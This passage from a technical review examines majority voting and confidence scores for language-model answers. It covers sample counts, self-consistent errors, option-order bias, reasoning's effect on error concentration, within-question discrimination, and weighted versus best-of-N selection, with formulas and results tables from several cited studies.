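All these results concern ranking, and the study reports no ECE. Without a fitted rescaling, there is no reason to treat the average of a vote share and a stated percentage as a probability.

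Byun and colleagues improved the ranking with a different second signal, a score that compares answers about the original image with answers about a slightly altered copy. Adding it to the confidence raised AUROC by 5.3 points on average, mostly on open-ended questions.

### How many samples are enough?

If a model gives an answer with probability s, the share of N samples with that answer has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/N). At s = 0.7, the standard error is 0.20 with five samples, 0.14 with ten, 0.10 with 20 and 0.05 with 100. Estimating s to within ±0.1 with 95% confidence at this value takes about 80 samples per question.

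Metrics settle much sooner because they average over many questions. If the answer being scored is fixed in advance, the expected squared difference between its share V and its correctness z is

E(V − z)² = (s − z)² + s(1 − s)/N

The second term is the amount sampling noise adds to the Brier score. At s = 0.7 it is 0.042 with five samples, 0.021 with ten and 0.010 with 20, so 20 samples already give most of the possible improvement. The first term doesn't depend on N. It would remain even if the share were known exactly, and only a different confidence or a different model can reduce it.

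The formula is only approximate for a majority vote, since the winning answer can change with N. Small samples also inflate the winner's share, because the vote picks whichever answer happened to appear most often. On the second type of question in the earlier example, where the most likely answer has a probability of 0.6, the winner's share averages 0.76 with three samples, 0.70 with five and 0.62 with 21.

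Wang, Song and colleagues found that the Brier score for vote share levelled off at about eight samples in the one model they examined. Lyu and colleagues found that it levelled off after 15 to 20, with most of the improvement in the first three to five. Byun and colleagues recommend at least ten samples.

Cole and colleagues published figures for both ranking and calibration on the unambiguous Natural Questions.

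| Samples | Agreement: AUROC | Agreement: ECE | Distinct answers: AUROC | Distinct answers: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.789 | 0.155 | 0.749 | 0.132 |
| 5 | 0.811 | 0.116 | 0.791 | 0.086 |
| 8 | 0.826 | 0.099 | 0.806 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.830 | 0.103 | 0.814 | 0.152 |

Agreement improved on both metrics up to eight samples and then hardly changed. The measure based on distinct answers, 1 − m/N, kept getting better at ranking, but its calibration was best at five samples and then got worse. Its scale depends on N, so when all the samples agree, it is 0.67 with three samples and 0.90 with ten, whatever the model's accuracy. A rescaling fitted at one sample size may therefore be wrong at another.

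The compute needed for extra samples depends on the length of the answers. Byun and colleagues counted the tokens their models generated for closed questions, such as those with a yes-or-no answer. Ten short answers took 29 tokens in total, compared with 26 for one reply with a stated confidence. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before each answer, so even a second sample adds thousands more and roughly doubles the total.

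## When do samples agree on a wrong answer?

Samples agree on a wrong answer when most of a model's errors on a question are the same wrong answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. If its errors are spread evenly over six wrong answers, each comes up 10% of the time, and voting over many samples raises accuracy on the question from 40% toward 100%. If its errors are all the same wrong answer, that answer comes up 60% of the time, and voting lowers accuracy toward 0%.

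### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

As samples are added, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, so accuracy improves on questions where that answer is right and gets worse where it is wrong. These changes happen at different speeds, so the average accuracy over a benchmark can change direction. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, observed this with GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice physics questions, where accuracy rose and then fell as they added votes.

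For questions with two possible answers, Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, builds a full theory of these curves from one formula. Let q be the probability that a single sample is right, and Pₙ(q) the probability that the majority of 2n + 1 samples is right. Two more samples can change the result only if the current margin is one vote and both new samples go to the losing side. The probability that this turns a wrong majority into a right one is C · qⁿ⁺²(1 − q)ⁿ⁺¹, where C is the number of ways to choose n + 1 samples from 2n + 1. The probability of the opposite change is C · qⁿ⁺¹(1 − q)ⁿ⁺². Subtracting the second from the first gives

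Pₙ₊₁(q) − Pₙ(q) = C · [q(1 − q)]ⁿ⁺¹ · (2q − 1)

The factor 2q − 1 is positive when the model is more likely to give the right answer and negative when it is more likely to give the wrong one. The factor q(1 − q) determines how quickly the changes die out. It is largest at q = ½, so the changes die out most slowly on questions where the model is nearly evenly split.

In an example benchmark, q is 0.9 on 70% of the questions and 0.4 on the other 30%. The middle columns show how much each group raises or lowers overall accuracy compared with the previous row.

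| Samples | Change from easy questions | Change from hard questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 0.750 |
| 3 | +0.050 | −0.014 | 0.786 |
| 5 | +0.014 | −0.010 | 0.789 |
| 7 | +0.004 | −0.008 | 0.785 |
| 23 | +0.002 | −0.038 | 0.749 |
| Unlimited | 0.000 | −0.049 | 0.700 |

With five samples, the vote is right on 99% of the easy questions, so more samples can improve it very little there. It is right on 32% of the hard questions, and that share gradually falls as more samples are added. From 23 samples onwards, voting is less accurate than drawing one sample. Accuracy in the two-type example used earlier for calibration rises and falls for the same reason.

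Chen and colleagues derive the best number of samples for such a mixture. If a share α of the questions has q = p₁, above one half, and the rest have q = p₂, below one half, it is

K\* = 2 · ln[ α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)) ] / ln[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ]

For the example, this gives 4.6, which rounds to five, the number of samples at which accuracy peaks in the table. However, the paper's condition for which mixtures have accuracy that rises and then falls appears to have an inequality reversed. As printed, it predicts that accuracy on this mixture never falls.

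Accuracy can also fall at first and then rise as samples are added. If q is 0.6 on half the questions and 0.1 on the other half, accuracy drops from 0.350 with one sample to 0.338 with three, then climbs towards 0.500. In this case, the model favours the right answer on the questions nearest an even split.

Single-sample accuracy does not determine how accuracy changes as votes are added. Liu constructs five sets of questions, each with 75% single-sample accuracy. With more votes, accuracy stays flat on one set, falls on another, dips and recovers on a third, rises and then falls on a fourth, and rises slowly on the fifth. Liu also proves that drawing J samples per question, even on an unlimited number of questions, generally determines accuracy only up to J votes. Predicting accuracy at forty votes from ten samples per question therefore requires an assumption about the mix of questions.

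### Small models on hard science questions

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how voting affects accuracy on each of the 198 four-option questions in GPQA Diamond. Two small models that don't use extended reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question 64 times at temperature 0.7. Voting over 64 samples raised Qwen's mean accuracy from 0.342 to 0.369 and Llama's from 0.273 to 0.313, but lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

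Mean accuracy can rise while accuracy on most questions falls, because the possible gains are larger than the possible losses. If the right answer loses the vote, its probability was at most one half, so accuracy on that question falls by at most 50 points. If the right answer wins, its probability may have been only just above one quarter, so accuracy can rise by nearly 75 points. The largest loss was 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70 points, respectively.

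The 56.6% figure makes voting look more harmful than it is. A question counts as harmed if its most common answer is wrong and the right answer appeared even once among the samples. The share of harmed questions is therefore close to the vote's error rate, which was 63% for Qwen and 69% for Llama, and mainly reflects how often these models favour a wrong option. If the model was right only 2% of the time on a harmed question, voting lowers accuracy on that question by only two percentage points.

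The benchmark contained a mixture of easy and hard questions. Accuracy varied between questions far more than chance would explain, and Qwen was almost always right or almost always wrong on 45 of them. Yet on the 151 questions Bahuguna held back to test predictions, Qwen's mean accuracy stayed within about half a point as the number of samples increased from 1 to 64. A mixture makes it possible for accuracy to rise and fall, but whether it does depends on the balance between easy and hard questions.

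Agreement was a poor guide to which answers were right.

| Share of samples giving the most common answer | Qwen: questions | Qwen: correct | Llama: questions | Llama: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–50% | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 50–75% | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 75–100% | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

Llama's highest-agreement group was the least accurate of its three, at 28.6%. With only 35 questions, that figure has a standard error of about 8 points, so the group may not be worse than the others. Llama also scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, which leaves little knowledge for agreement to reflect. Qwen's results are more informative because its highest-agreement answers were clearly more accurate than the rest, yet almost half of those high-agreement answers were still wrong.

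Agreement did help save computation. Bahuguna tested a rule that accepts the leading answer after eight samples if at least 75% of them agree, and otherwise takes a vote over 64. For Qwen, the rule was almost as accurate as always using 64 samples (0.368 against 0.369) and used 63% as many. When a large majority of samples already agree, more samples seldom change the winning answer, whether or not it is right.

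### When every sample makes the same error

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case. For each question that a model got wrong with greedy decoding, they drew 15 samples at temperature 0.5. They call the error self-consistent if all 15 samples have the same meaning as the greedy answer. For each model, they built two test sets, one whose wrong answers were all self-consistent errors and one whose wrong answers were all errors where the samples differed. The table gives the AUROC of several error detectors for Llama-3.1-8B on the SciQ science questions.

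| Detector | Samples differ | All samples share the error |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.8820 | 0.4608 |
| Token probabilities | 0.8192 | 0.6325 |
| P(True) | 0.7625 | 0.6251 |
| Classifier trained on the model's hidden states | 0.9249 | 0.7917 |
| The same, plus a classifier on a second model's hidden states | 0.9408 | 0.8659 |

Semantic entropy's AUROC on self-consistent errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and two sets of questions. This failure follows almost directly from how Tan and colleagues chose the errors. Semantic entropy is zero for every one of them, so the wrong answer looks at least as certain as any right one.

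The declines in the other rows are more informative because those detectors don't measure agreement between samples. P(True) also fell, so a model that keeps repeating an error is more likely to judge it correct when asked. The classifier trained on hidden states (the model's internal activations) did better but still fell by 13 points.

A detector's overall AUROC averages over wrong answers, so it depends on the mix of errors in the test. If half of Llama's errors were self-consistent, semantic entropy would score about 0.67. Tan and colleagues compared nine models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models made far fewer errors on which samples differed, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Semantic entropy can thus become worse at finding a model's errors as the model improves, because the errors it can detect become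 a smaller share of the total.

A second model can detect some of the remaining errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is why adding the second model's hidden states raised AUROC from 0.7917 to 0.8659 in the table.

### How much agreement depends on the order of the options?

Samples can also agree because a model tends to choose the option in a particular position in the list. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* tested this as part of a larger study of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. In the main study, 53 people in a graduate course collected 265,000 samples on GPQA Diamond and AIME, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. The table gives the GPQA results for prompts that did not ask for step-by-step reasoning.

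| Model | Mean vote share | Accuracy of the vote | Answers with at least 80% agreement | Error rate among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 0.40 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 0.52 | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other more than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but its answers were no more accurate, so more of its high-agreement answers were wrong. In a separate comparison using GPT-4.1 mini, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the error rate among high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%.

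To measure the effect of position, the study repeated 48 of the questions with the options in two random orders. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's vote fell from 0.50 to 0.29, and GPT-4.1's fell from 0.46 to 0.39. The intervals around these figures overlap, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But the vote's answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, compared with 25% for an even spread. Some of the agreement between samples therefore came from an option's letter rather than its content. If the options were shuffled between samples, samples that agree only on the letter should give visibly different answers.

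The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record which version of each model they used, which makes the main figures hard to reproduce. A smaller rerun with recorded versions, using 48 questions and 20 samples each, showed the same pattern. GPT-4.1 had a mean vote share of 0.89, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4.1 mini, and both were right on 48% of the questions. GPT-4.1 also had a higher ECE (0.41 compared with 0.34), though that gap could be due to chance in a test this small. Some GPQA questions also appear to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer marked as correct, which would inflate the number of confident errors.

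### Does reasoning concentrate errors?

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tests the effect of reasoning with Qwen3, a family of open models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Comparing models that reason at length with other models can't isolate this effect, because the two groups also differ in training, size and much else. The 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks, eight times with reasoning on and eight times with it off.

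The outcome measured was the collision index, the probability that two wrong samples for the same question give the same answer. If a question has n wrong samples, of which nₐ give the wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose three of eight samples are right and five are wrong.

| How the five wrong samples split | Collision index | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20/20 = 1.0 | wrong, 5 to 3 |
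| 4 and 1 | 12/20 = 0.6 | wrong, 4 to 3 |
| 3, 1 and 1 | 6/20 = 0.3 | tied at 3 |
| 2, 2 and 1 | 4/20 = 0.2 | right, 3 to 2 |

In the South Pole example, with five samples for 1911, two for 1912 and one for 1909, the index is 2/6, or 0.33.

Turning reasoning on raised the average index in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks), by a median of 0.133. The last two columns show the share of questions in what Althoubi calls the danger zone, where fewer than half the samples were right.

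| Benchmark | Collision index, 8B: off → on | Collision index, 32B: off → on | Danger zone, 8B: off → on | Danger zone, 32B: off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.297 → 0.487 | 11.4% → 3.4% | 11.8% → 3.0% |
| AIME | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.096 → 0.193 | 79.8% → 17.0% | 78.7% → 13.9% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.163 → 0.594 | 30.5% → 6.0% | 31.4% → 4.8% |
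| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.609 → 0.744 | 47.0% → 33.9% | 38.8% → 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.590 → 0.771 | 21.4% → 15.0% | 18.6% → 11.4% |

On the mathematics benchmarks, reasoning also roughly halved the number of different answers. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model gave 339 distinct answers on MATH-500 with reasoning on and 522 with it off. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the options were the same in both modes, but the errors were concentrated on fewer of them with reasoning on. A fixed preference for certain option positions can't by itself explain that difference, because both modes used the same weights and prompts.

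The index can be computed only for questions with at least two wrong samples, so the set of questions differs between reasoning on and reasoning off. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model had 25 such questions with reasoning on and 117 with it off, and the 25 were presumably harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only questions with at least two wrong samples in both modes. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, by a median of 0.124. Many of the individual comparisons are too small to be conclusive, and only six of the original ten have a 95% interval that excludes zero. All ten involve two sizes of one model family.

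One would expect voting to help less when errors are concentrated. On MATH-500, moving from one sample to eight did add only 1.1 points on average for four reasoning models, compared with 3.5 points for four non-reasoning ones. But the reasoning models started at about 95–96% accuracy and had much less room to improve. Althoubi corrected for this by dividing each gain by the largest gain possible:

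fraction captured = (accuracy with 8 samples − accuracy with 1) / (1 − accuracy with 1)

The reasoning models captured an average fraction of 0.250 of the possible gain, and the others captured 0.249. These groups include models from families other than Qwen3. For the same Qwen3 weights, the fraction was 0.308 with reasoning on and 0.321 with it off at 8 billion parameters, and 0.286 and 0.301 at 32 billion. The close agreement is partly luck, because the reasoning models gained only three to eight questions out of 500. On the other four benchmarks combined, the reasoning models captured a larger fraction than the others, 0.163 against 0.091.

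When at least half of the samples are right, the vote is almost certain to be right, however the errors are distributed. The concentration of errors matters on the remaining questions, and reasoning cut their average share from 36.9% to 13.6%. This drop helps to explain why reasoning did not hurt voting more. On questions with some right samples but fewer than half, voting seemed to produce the right answer less often with reasoning than without it (6.7% against 13.0% for the smaller model and 14.9% against 20.1% for the larger), but there were too few of these questions to rule out chance.

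Concentrated errors may also make agreement a slightly weaker confidence signal. When reasoning was turned on, the smaller model's AUROC of agreement fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other benchmarks combined. The larger model showed the same pattern, though the direction varied between individual benchmarks.

### How far do these results carry to frontier models?

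The voting formula applies to a model of any size, so voting will also select whichever answer a frontier model favours. However, the error rates of small models do not apply to frontier models. Qwen2.5-7B favoured a wrong option on most GPQA Diamond questions, and voting would select a wrong answer far less often with a model that favours the right option on most questions.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) provide the most direct evidence on recent commercial models in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions. They compared each model's answer to the original question with its answers to three variants, for example with the options reordered or the text paraphrased or translated, rather than simply drawing repeated samples. They then gave each group of answers a consistency score from 0 to 1.

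| Consistency score | Observations | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 20,792 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 2,378 | 801 | 33.7% |

High-consistency answers were wrong only 5.8% of the time, far below the 48% for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, though the questions also differed. Consistency was informative, since the error rate was almost six times as high below the threshold. But 60% of all errors were above it, mainly because 90% of the observations were. In 77.7% of these high-consistency errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. The figure was 69.7% for the variants closest to ordinary resampling, which repeated the question with different reasoning prompts. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to a perfect score of 1 only reduced consistent errors from 5.24% to 5.05% of all observations.

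*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* also includes a small test of Claude models, with ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. But its overall accuracy was only 58%, while in Althoubi's tests the much smaller Qwen3-32B reached 69.5% on the full benchmark with reasoning on. The choice of questions or the way the study queried Opus 4.7 may have lowered its accuracy, so 36% is probably a poor estimate of its error rate on high-agreement answers in normal use.

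Frontier models make few errors on easier benchmarks, so voting has little to correct. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 98% with one sample to 99.6% with 15. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained only 0.4 points from 20 samples on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. Loo concludes that the extra samples are rarely worth their cost. By Althoubi's measure, though, Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 80% of the possible gain, so its few single-sample errors on MATH-500 were mostly not concentrated on one wrong answer. These results are weak evidence in either direction, because the tests were small and a second model chose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes.

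Using several frontier models instead of one does not make their errors independent. Zhang and colleagues found 159 cases in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. Some excess is natural, since hard questions are hard for both models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models used as judges. It estimated that the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and found stronger dependence among the most accurate frontier models.

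## Why can a calibrated confidence fail to pick the best sample?

Taubenfeld and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary benchmark that has two kinds of question. The model answers the easy ones correctly 95% of the time and the hard ones 5% of the time. Each answer's confidence equals the model's accuracy on that kind of question, either 0.95 or 0.05. This confidence is perfectly calibrated and ranks answers well across questions, with an AUROC of 0.95 if the two kinds are equally common. But all the samples for any one question have the same confidence, so the confidence can't help choose among them.

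With s(x, y) = a(x) + b(x, y), this confidence is just a(x), which is the same for every answer to a question. Choosing among those answers depends on b(x, y), which calibration and AUROC barely measure.

### Measuring discrimination within a question

Within-question discrimination (WQD) compares right and wrong samples for the same question. If question q has R_q right samples and W_q wrong ones, it has R_q · W_q such pairs, and

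WQD = (pairs in which the right sample scores higher) / Σ_q R_q · W_q

where the numerator also covers all questions. In the South Pole example, five right samples and three wrong ones make 15 pairs. The right samples have P(True) values between 0.62 and 0.72. All five beat the sample for 1909, at 0.30, and all five lose to both samples for 1912, at 0.80. WQD is therefore 5/15, or 0.33. This is worse than chance, and best-of-8 picks 1912.

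Now add an easy question with seven right samples at 0.95 and one wrong sample at 0.90.

| Pairs of one right and one wrong sample | Number | Right sample scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the South Pole question | 15 | 5 |
| Both from the easy question | 7 | 7 |
| From different questions | 26 | 21 |

WQD over both questions is 12/22, or 0.55, while AUROC over all 16 samples is 33/48, or 0.69. With more questions, the last row would hold a larger share of the pairs that AUROC compares.

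Questions on which all samples are right, or all are wrong, contribute nothing to WQD. Questions with an even split between right and wrong samples count most. With 30 samples, a 15–15 split gives 225 pairs of one right and one wrong sample, while a 29–1 split gives 29.

Taubenfeld and colleagues' printed formula gives no credit for ties. But they report a WQD of 52.2% for a method that can only output 0 or 1. Such a method must produce many ties, so they probably gave ties half credit or left them out. With half credit, the confidence in their imaginary benchmark would have a WQD of 50%.

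### How confidence-weighted voting works

Taubenfeld and colleagues introduced WQD to explain the results of confidence-weighted voting. The method turns each sample's score cᵢ into a weight,

wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/T)

and returns the answer with the largest total weight. The table applies this to the South Pole samples, using P(True) as the score.

| T | Weight on 1911 | Weight on 1912 | Weight on 1909 | Answer returned |
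|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 1911 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 1911 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 1912 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1912 |

The result changes at about T = 0.126. At T = 0.02, the wrong answer has 98% of the weight, so the winning answer's share of the weight is not a trustworthy confidence without separate calibration.

Adding the same amount to every score for a question multiplies the numerator and denominator of the formula by the same factor, so the weights stay the same. The a(x) part therefore cancels, as it does in best-of-N. With the confidence from the imaginary benchmark, every sample gets equal weight and the method becomes a plain majority vote.

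Giving right samples more weight can greatly reduce the number of samples a vote needs. Suppose a question has only two possible answers and each sample is right 60% of the time. Taubenfeld and colleagues calculate that a plain vote needs 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy. If right samples counted double, X right samples out of n would win whenever 2X > n − X, so X would have to exceed only n/3 instead of n/2. Fewer than ten samples would be enough. Real scores are much less reliable, since always giving right samples double weight would require identifying which ones are right.

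### The method with the lowest ECE saved the fewest samples

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 2 billion to 123 billion parameters. They used the GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro and BBH datasets. For each question, they drew 30 samples and repeatedly took random subsets to simulate drawing fewer. They tuned T on 10% of the questions for each model and scoring method.

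They compared four scores. Response probability is the length-normalized likelihood of the whole solution. For the two verbalized scores, the model states either a number from 0 to 100 or a 0 or 1 ("Verbal Binary"). P(True) uses the same prompt as Verbal Binary but takes the probability of the token "1". The table shows averages over all models and datasets, with ECE and the Brier score computed after temperature scaling.

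| Score | ECE | Brier score | WQD | Samples saved | Relative gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal Binary | 0.005 | 0.187 | 52.2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Verbal 0–100 | 0.046 | 0.173 | 56.1% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Response probability | 0.090 | 0.192 | 59.0% | 31% | 0.8% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 0.182 | 62.3% | 46% | 1.1% |

The last two columns compare a weighted vote over ten samples with unweighted voting. With P(True), ten weighted samples were as accurate as 18.6 unweighted ones on average, so weighting required 46% fewer samples.

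Verbal Binary had the lowest ECE and the smallest saving. Its low ECE may have the same cause as Method A's, since a model that nearly always outputs 1 gives nearly every sample the same rescaled confidence. Low ECE did not always come with a small saving, though, since P(True) had the second-lowest ECE and the largest saving. The four scores rank in the same order by WQD as by saving, but four averages are little evidence for a general rule, and two of the savings differ by only one point.

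Even P(True) discriminated weakly. Across the 36 combinations of model and dataset, its WQD ranged from 53.5% for the largest Qwen model on BBH to 81.4% for the 22-billion-parameter Mistral model on GSM8K. Larger models did not consistently score higher. On MATH, for example, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma scored 71.8%, while the 27-billion-parameter version scored 62.9%.

The method looks more powerful when measured by samples saved than by accuracy gained. P(True) saved the most samples on GSM8K (53%) but raised accuracy there by only 0.6%. On MATH, it saved 34% and raised accuracy by 2.0%. A plain vote needs many more samples to match even a tiny gain when extra samples barely improve its accuracy.

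The results also depended on tuning T. With T fixed at 1, the saving from P(True) fell from 46% to 30%, and the 0–100 score made voting 1.4% less accurate. At T = 1, a ten-point difference on that scale multiplies a sample's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the sample with the highest stated confidence nearly always wins the vote.

To see what the confidence scores reflected, two doctoral students read 90 solutions to MMLU-Pro questions without knowing the scores or the right answers. They found signs of poor reasoning in 67% of the solutions with relatively low confidence and 33% of those with relatively high confidence. Low-confidence solutions more often reached a result that was not among the options (38% against 13%) or left a calculation unfinished (22% against 2%).

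### Why does picking the top sample do worse than weighting?

A confidence score can be good enough to weight votes but too weak to choose an answer by itself. Taubenfeld and colleagues also tested best-of-10, which picks the sample with the highest P(True) out of ten. It was 4.5% less accurate than a plain vote over the same ten samples, and about as accurate as a plain vote over 5.4 samples. Using P(True) only to break ties saved 28% of samples. That is more than half of the benefit of weighting, and it never overturns a clear majority.

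Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, found the same weakness in another score, self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the answer. On mathematics problems with clear final answers, picking the sample with the highest self-certainty was less accurate than majority voting. They attribute this to occasional samples with misleadingly high scores.

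Their remedy ranks the N samples by score and gives the sample in position r a vote of (N − r + 1)^p. When p is 0, this is a majority vote, and as p grows, it approaches best-of-N. For the South Pole samples, 1911 beats 1912 by 20 votes to 15 when p = 1, but loses by 90 to 113 when p = 2. Using ranks limits the influence of a single extreme score, but someone still has to choose p.

External reward models have a similar problem. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) points out that best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct sample outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Every additional wrong sample is another chance for a wrong answer to get a very high score. On one MMLU-Pro mathematics question, a single sample from Qwen2.5-3B was correct 30% of the time, and best-of-N stayed below 80% no matter how many samples it used. On about 175 of 500 questions,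 best-of-64 was correct between 10% and 90% of the time, so its answer depended heavily on which samples were drawn.

Rakhsha and colleagues therefore draw many small random subsets of the N samples, with replacement, pick the highest-scoring sample in each subset, and take a majority vote over those picks. This method beat best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of model, reward model and benchmark. Subset size plays a similar role to T and p. In the South Pole example, the highest-scoring answer is 1911 in 55% of subsets of two, but 1912 in 58% of subsets of three. They also have a procedure for choosing the size automatically.

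### Why did a later study find no benefit from weighting?

Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes on eight models and five benchmarks, with eight samples per question. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting after a Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test when there are many tests. Even without the correction, five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

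| | Taubenfeld and colleagues | Althoubi |
|---|---|---|
| Models | nine, none of them reasoning models | eight, four of them with reasoning on |
| Questions per model | about 17,000 | 1,171 |
| Samples in each vote | 5 or 10 | 8 |
| Best or main signals | P(True) | a probe, token entropy, log-probability, length, agreement, hedging, and all six combined |
| Scale of the weights | tuned for each model and score | no tuning described for single signals |
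| Statistics | results pooled over about 150,000 model–question pairs | 280 separate tests |

Much of the disagreement comes from the statistics. In Althoubi's study, weighted and plain voting had different results in only 1,010 of 65,576 comparisons (1.5%), an average of 3.6 per combination. In an exact sign test, a combination would need at least 13 differences, all favouring the weighted vote, to pass the correction's strictest threshold. Few combinations could therefore have passed, even if weighting helped slightly. Althoubi acknowledges that this made the tests conservative.

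Where the two votes differed, the weighted one was right 56.3% of the time, or in about 569 cases against 441. If the other vote was right in all of those 441 cases, weighting raised accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points over all comparisons. The 569 to 441 split would be well beyond chance if the comparisons were independent, but the same questions recur across methods and models, so its significance is unclear.

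The choice of signals also limited what weighting could do. Weighting votes by agreement can't change the winner. If each vote counts in proportion to its answer's share, a split of 5, 2 and 1 becomes 25, 4 and 1. The combined signal also relied most on agreement, so it mostly reinforced the existing majority. Althoubi groups self-verification with the probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal state, and the probe seems to have represented that group. If so, the 280 tests did not include P(True), the best score in the earlier study.

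A high confidence signal can even be evidence against an answer. When Althoubi fitted the combined signal for Qwen3-8B, a high log-probability counted for the answer with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on, although the model's weights were the same. Weighting samples also has less to correct in reasoning models, because they make fewer errors and those errors are concentrated on fewer answers.

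The estimated effects are similar. Taubenfeld and colleagues found a relative gain of about 1% with their best score, while Althoubi found average gains of 0.15 percentage points on a benchmark with 500 questions and 0.61 points on one with 90. Together, the studies suggest that weighting usually adds little accuracy and that the gain depends on the model and the score, but they don't establish that weighting has no effect.

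Detecting such a small gain takes a large test. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) sampled 128 answers from Qwen3-1.7B to each of 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions and split them into 16 groups of eight. A group whose samples agreed kept most of its vote, while a divided group passed more of its vote to groups with similar reasoning. This raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%. On the 8,099 questions without a near-unanimous majority, the delegation method was right and the majority wrong 366 times, and the reverse happened 185 times. At the same rates, 500 questions drawn from the full set would produce about 15 wins and 8 losses, which would not be statistically significant even if this were the only comparison tested.

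The baseline makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The majority vote used one vote per group instead of all 128 samples, and the researchers counted ties as wrong, so some of the gain may come from resolving ties. Sakai and colleagues also found that P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.47 with this small model, so the score that worked best for Taubenfeld and colleagues would have been a poor choice here.

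### A score that separates questions but not samples

Bahuguna measured one score, the answer-token margin, both across and within questions, using the same samples. The margin is the log-probability of the chosen option at the answer token minus that of the best alternative. An earlier attempt had averaged the uncertainty of every token in a solution. Solutions had about 602 tokens on average and only one was the answer, so that average mostly reflected the wording of the reasoning.

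In a repeat of the Qwen2.5-7B run on GPQA Diamond, Bahuguna compared how often right and wrong samples had a margin above 10 nats. At a margin of 10 nats, the chosen option is about 22,000 times as probable as the next most likely option.

| Comparison | Right minus wrong, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All samples pooled | +5.9 | +1.6 to +9.9 |
| Within each question, then averaged | −1.4 | −5.0 to +2.2 |

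When all samples are pooled, 82.0% of the right ones and 76.2% of the wrong ones are above the threshold. This difference disappears when right and wrong samples are compared within the same question, using the 186 questions that had both. Margins tend to be larger on questions the model gets right more often, but they don't indicate which of its conflicting answers to a question is right.

The likely reason is that the model's answer is already fixed before it writes the letter. On the 69 questions that Bahuguna reserved for testing this idea, samples that contradicted the majority still had a median margin of at least 20.4 nats, or odds of more than 700 million to 1. The samples probably diverge earlier, in the reasoning that leads to each letter. Bahuguna infers this from the final token and did not observe where the answer became fixed.

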